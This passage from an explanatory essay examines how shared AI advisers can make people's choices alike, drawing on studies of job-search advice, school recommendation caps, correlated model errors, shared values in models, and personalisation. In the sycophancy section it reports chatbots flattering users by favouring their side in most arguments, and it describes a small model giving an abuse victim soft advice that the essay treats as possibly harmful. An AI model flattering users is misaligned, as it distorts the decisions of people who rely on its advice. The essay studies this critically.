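Ten copies are equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters, and 1,000 copies to only about 1.5. Errors should be less correlated among a coach's users than among these copies, because users supply different facts and sometimes ignore the advice.

Sharing an adviser leaves the average unchanged in the example, but it can also make the average worse. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that a group can make worse decisions overall by sharing an algorithm, even if the algorithm is more accurate than the alternative for any one member. For example, two firms that share a ranking of job applicants lose the second independent assessment they would get by evaluating each applicant separately.

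### Advice that works until everyone follows it

Shared advice can also fail when it is based on accurate information. Suppose 50 people apply for 40 jobs in a trade, so each has an 80% chance. Based on those odds, a coach recommends the trade to another 150 people. If they all apply, each applicant's chance falls to 20%, although the odds were right when the coach gave the advice.

Something like this happened in a Danish trial with about 92,000 unemployed people, reported in *The Direct and Indirect Effects of Online Job Search Advice* (Altmann, Glenny and colleagues, 2022). A dashboard on the public job website showed some people how many vacancies there were in the occupations they were searching in, showed others suggestions for other suitable occupations, and showed a third group both. The researchers also varied the share of people in each region who got this advice. Where fewer than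 half got it, the advice raised their earnings and working hours by 8.5–9.5% over the following year. Where more than three-quarters got it, they did no better than people without it.

Records of job applications suggest that the advised people were competing with each other for the same kinds of work. People without the advice didn't suffer and may even have benefited, since they faced less competition from others. The advice came from a dashboard rather than a chatbot, but this problem doesn't depend on the technology. Personalising the advice didn't prevent the crowding, because people with similar profiles got similar suggestions.

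One solution is to limit how many people receive each recommendation. In *Personalized Recommendations Without Inducing Congestion*, Chiang, Peng and colleagues (2026) worked with New York City's public schools, where 13- and 14-year-olds rank high school programmes and an algorithm assigns the places. The city tells applicants which programmes they have at least a 99% chance of getting into. In simulations, when every eligible child was recommended every suitable programme, admission to many of those programmes was no longer nearly certain. Children with the fewest good schools nearby lost the most. The researchers therefore capped the number of children who would be told about each programme, using simulations of the admissions process to find safe caps.

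They then tested the capped recommendations in the 2025–26 admissions round. Of the 444 children who got them, 16.4% applied to a recommended programme. In the control group of 822 children, 10.5% applied to a programme they would have been recommended. More of the first group also got a place in one (5.6% against 3.3%), though that difference could be due to chance. No child was rejected from a recommended programme, but this is only weak evidence that the caps work, because so few children took part that they might not have crowded each other out even without caps.

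A chatbot company could use caps too, but it would need to know how many places there are, how many users act on its advice and what its competitors' coaches are recommending. Caps are also hard to reconcile with a duty of loyalty, because the coach would have to avoid mentioning a good school to some users who would have got in, to protect everyone else's odds.

### Growth before connection

*Growth First, Care Second?* (Chen, Choi and colleagues, 2026) looked for shared values in models from three companies. It used 5,728 dilemmas from four Reddit forums, on careers, friendship, advice from men and advice from women. Each dilemma had two options, such as moving to a city or staying in a small town.

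GPT-4o labelled the main value behind each option in one to four words. In that example, the labels were "fulfillment" for the city and "stability" for the small town. Two of the researchers checked 800 of these labels, and both accepted 92% of them. The full set contained 2,288 different values. Software grouped these by meaning, then grouped them again, until four broad values remained: growth (including exploration), security, achievement and connection (including care for others).

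GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Gemini 2.5 Flash then picked one option in each dilemma, without explaining their choice. The researchers calculated a winning rate for each value:

$$R_i = \frac{R_{ij} + R_{ik} + R_{il}}{3}$$

*R_ij* is the share of dilemmas between values *i* and *j* in which the model picked the option that supported *i*. A model with no preference would score about 0.5 on every value.

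Connection had the lowest win rate in all three models. Growth beat connection and security, and roughly tied with achievement. Growth also beat connection in each of the four forums, though for DeepSeek the gap in the men's forum could be due to chance. The models adapted somewhat to the setting, favouring security more often in the women's forum than in the careers forum.

The overall gap between growth and connection is very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001 for every model), but it isn't necessarily large. With 4,000 dilemmas, a model that picked growth 53% of the time would also reach p < 0.001. GPT-4o's preference for growth over security was less certain (p = 0.018). More than half of the dilemmas came from the women's forum, so the overall figures mostly reflect that forum.

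The researchers didn't compare the models with people, which is the bigger gap in the evidence. If many of the posts describe friendships that have gone bad, a wise friend would often recommend leaving too. The researchers also assigned only one value to each option, although someone may move to a city both to grow and to be near a sister. The study is reasonable evidence that three companies' models lean the same way when they have to choose, but it doesn't show that the lean is wrong or that users adopt it.

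### Whether a second chatbot is a second opinion

If the woman with the job offer asks three companies' chatbots and they all suggest moving, she may think she has three opinions. *Reach Into The CHOIR* (2026) uses the term "false plurality" for cases where systems only seem to give independent views. There is good reason to expect some false plurality. According to *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026), developers train their models to predict the next word in overlapping collections of web text and refine them in similar ways.

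The evidence on wording is weaker than it first appeared. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) compared models' replies to open-ended requests, using software that converts each reply into numbers representing its meaning. Replies from different models scored 71–82% for similarity on average. But Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, point out that any two replies to the same request share a topic and much of their vocabulary. Even replies that expressed different ideas typically scored 70–72%. Some real convergence remained. When 15 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, about 81% of the replies compared it to a river. But nobody had given people the same task, and many of them might have chosen a river too.

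Shared errors matter more than shared metaphors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. Some of this agreement is to be expected, because certain wrong answers tempt everyone. But the more accurate models were more alike in their errors, even when they came from different companies. The models tested are now old, and if the pattern has continued, the errors of current models may be even more alike.

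Agreement between chatbots is less informative when they tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose two chatbots are each right on 80% of yes-or-no questions. If their errors are unrelated, they are both wrong on 4% of questions, and an answer they agree on is right 94% of the time. If they are both wrong on 14%, an agreed answer is right only 84% of the time, which is little better than relying on one chatbot.

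Chatbots can give relationship advice in a similar tone but differ in how much they encourage the user to leave. *Recognition Without Authorization* (van Nuenen, 2026) tested inexpensive models from Google, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Mistral on 11,565 posts from Reddit's relationship advice forum. All four were more hesitant, more positive and more inclined to use the language of therapy than the top human comments. But on a scale of how far the wording favoured leaving over staying, the models ranged from 0.20 to 0.40, while the human comments scored 0.58.

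The tone itself can do harm. One woman wrote that her husband monitored her phone and timed her trips to the grocery store. The top comment told her to start planning her exit, while OpenAI's GPT-4.1-nano suggested an open conversation about boundaries and perhaps couples counselling. If millions of people in her position get a reply like that, many may stay longer than they should. Stronger models might do better. The forum's voters reward blunt advice to leave, which would sometimes be wrong, so the forum isn't a neutral standard.

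Human advice is often uniform too. Bestsellers give millions of readers the same plan, and doctors follow shared guidelines, usually to their patients' benefit. Bakshi and colleagues cite evidence that human financial advisers often give similar portfolios to clients with different profiles. They also cite a study in which clients' stated attitude to risk affected a language model's advice about three times as strongly as it affected that of human advisers. Jo (2026) argues in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that whether models agree "too much" depends on the baseline for independence that researchers choose. For an AI coach, a sensible baseline is the advice its users would otherwise have got, and many of them would have relied on a bestseller or had no advice at all.

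### Whether users end up choosing alike

The best evidence on people's choices comes from Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*. They gave 1,510 Americans ten tasks each from a set of 30, such as dividing money with a stranger, investing or estimating a tax bill. People first said which way they were leaning, then either decided straight away or chatted with GPT-4o or GPT-5.2 for about three minutes before deciding.

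Without a chat, people who leaned in opposite directions ended up about 1.03 standard deviations apart. The chat reduced this gap by 0.22, or about a fifth. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, and 82% had predicted the opposite, that a flattering chatbot would push people further apart. The chatbot favoured the user's side in 62% of the arguments it raised, but the other 38% seem to have been enough to bring people closer together.

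Some of this convergence was plainly useful, because the chat made people 0.12 standard deviations more accurate on tasks with a correct answer. People converged about as much on matters of preference, where it's harder to say whether they had learned something or just drifted towards the model's view. The gap is a difference between two averages, so people on each side may have remained as varied as before. Sharing information also doesn't always make a crowd less diverse, and the forecasting trial by Schoenegger and colleagues found no consistent sign that making people's forecasts more alike had damaged their combined accuracy.

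Flattery worked against convergence. When the researchers told the chatbot to make people more confident in the choice they were leaning towards, the gap was about the same as with no chat. So a company that makes its coach less sycophantic may also make its users more alike. That seems worth it when the coach tells them something true that they had overlooked.

### What personalisation can restore

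Giving each user a different, personalised reply may only partly solve the problem. In *The Basic B**** Effect*, Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues (2025) tested AI agents that chose films, books and podcasts for 348 people. A generic agent picked much more popular titles than people picked for themselves. An agent with a summary of the person's ChatGPT history picked less popular ones, which made people more distinct from each other. But its picks for each person were more alike than that person's own, even though they covered the genres about as evenly. It also wasn't generally more likely to give unusual selections to people with unusual taste. These agents chose for people, who might have rejected some of the titles if the AI had only suggested them.

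A coach can tailor every detail of its advice while applying the same values to everyone. Suppose a farmer and an accountant each ask whether to leave home for a better job. The farmer's reply mentions the harvest and his father's bad hip, and the accountant's mentions her mortgage and her choir. If both replies treat the job as the chance to grow and everything else as an obstacle, the two users have received the same advice with different personal details.

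A developer could test for this by changing only the user's stated values and checking whether the recommendation changes at the right point. With the made-up scores for the woman's job offer, moving is better for anyone who gives their career more than half the weight. Suppose 1,000 users have her exact options, with career weights spread evenly from 0 to 1. A fair coach would tell 500 of them to move. A coach that recommends moving to everyone with a weight above 0.35 would tell 650 to move, 150 of them wrongly, even though its advice did depend on their values.

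Existing tests suggest this is a real risk. When van Nuenen told the models to reply like a commenter on the relationship forum, they hedged less and their advice on whether to leave moved closer to the forum's. But they already told people less often than the forum did that they were allowed to act, and that gap grew. Rahman and colleagues also cite audits in which models' Western values persisted when researchers gave the models different personas or translated the questions. Changing a model's persona isn't quite the same as giving it a user's profile, though, and the models in the savings study responded strongly when only a client's attitude to risk changed.

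That study also shows how correcting a shared error can make advice more uniform. When Bakshi and colleagues warned the models that the client's answer about risk was unreliable, some models gave steadier advice but moved cautious clients towards a generic middle. The recommended share of stocks for people unwilling to take any risk rose from 4% to 22%. Asking the client one clarifying question worked better in a scripted test. It removed nearly all of the unwanted change in the advice when the client corrected a mistaken answer, and the advice still changed when the client confirmed a new attitude.
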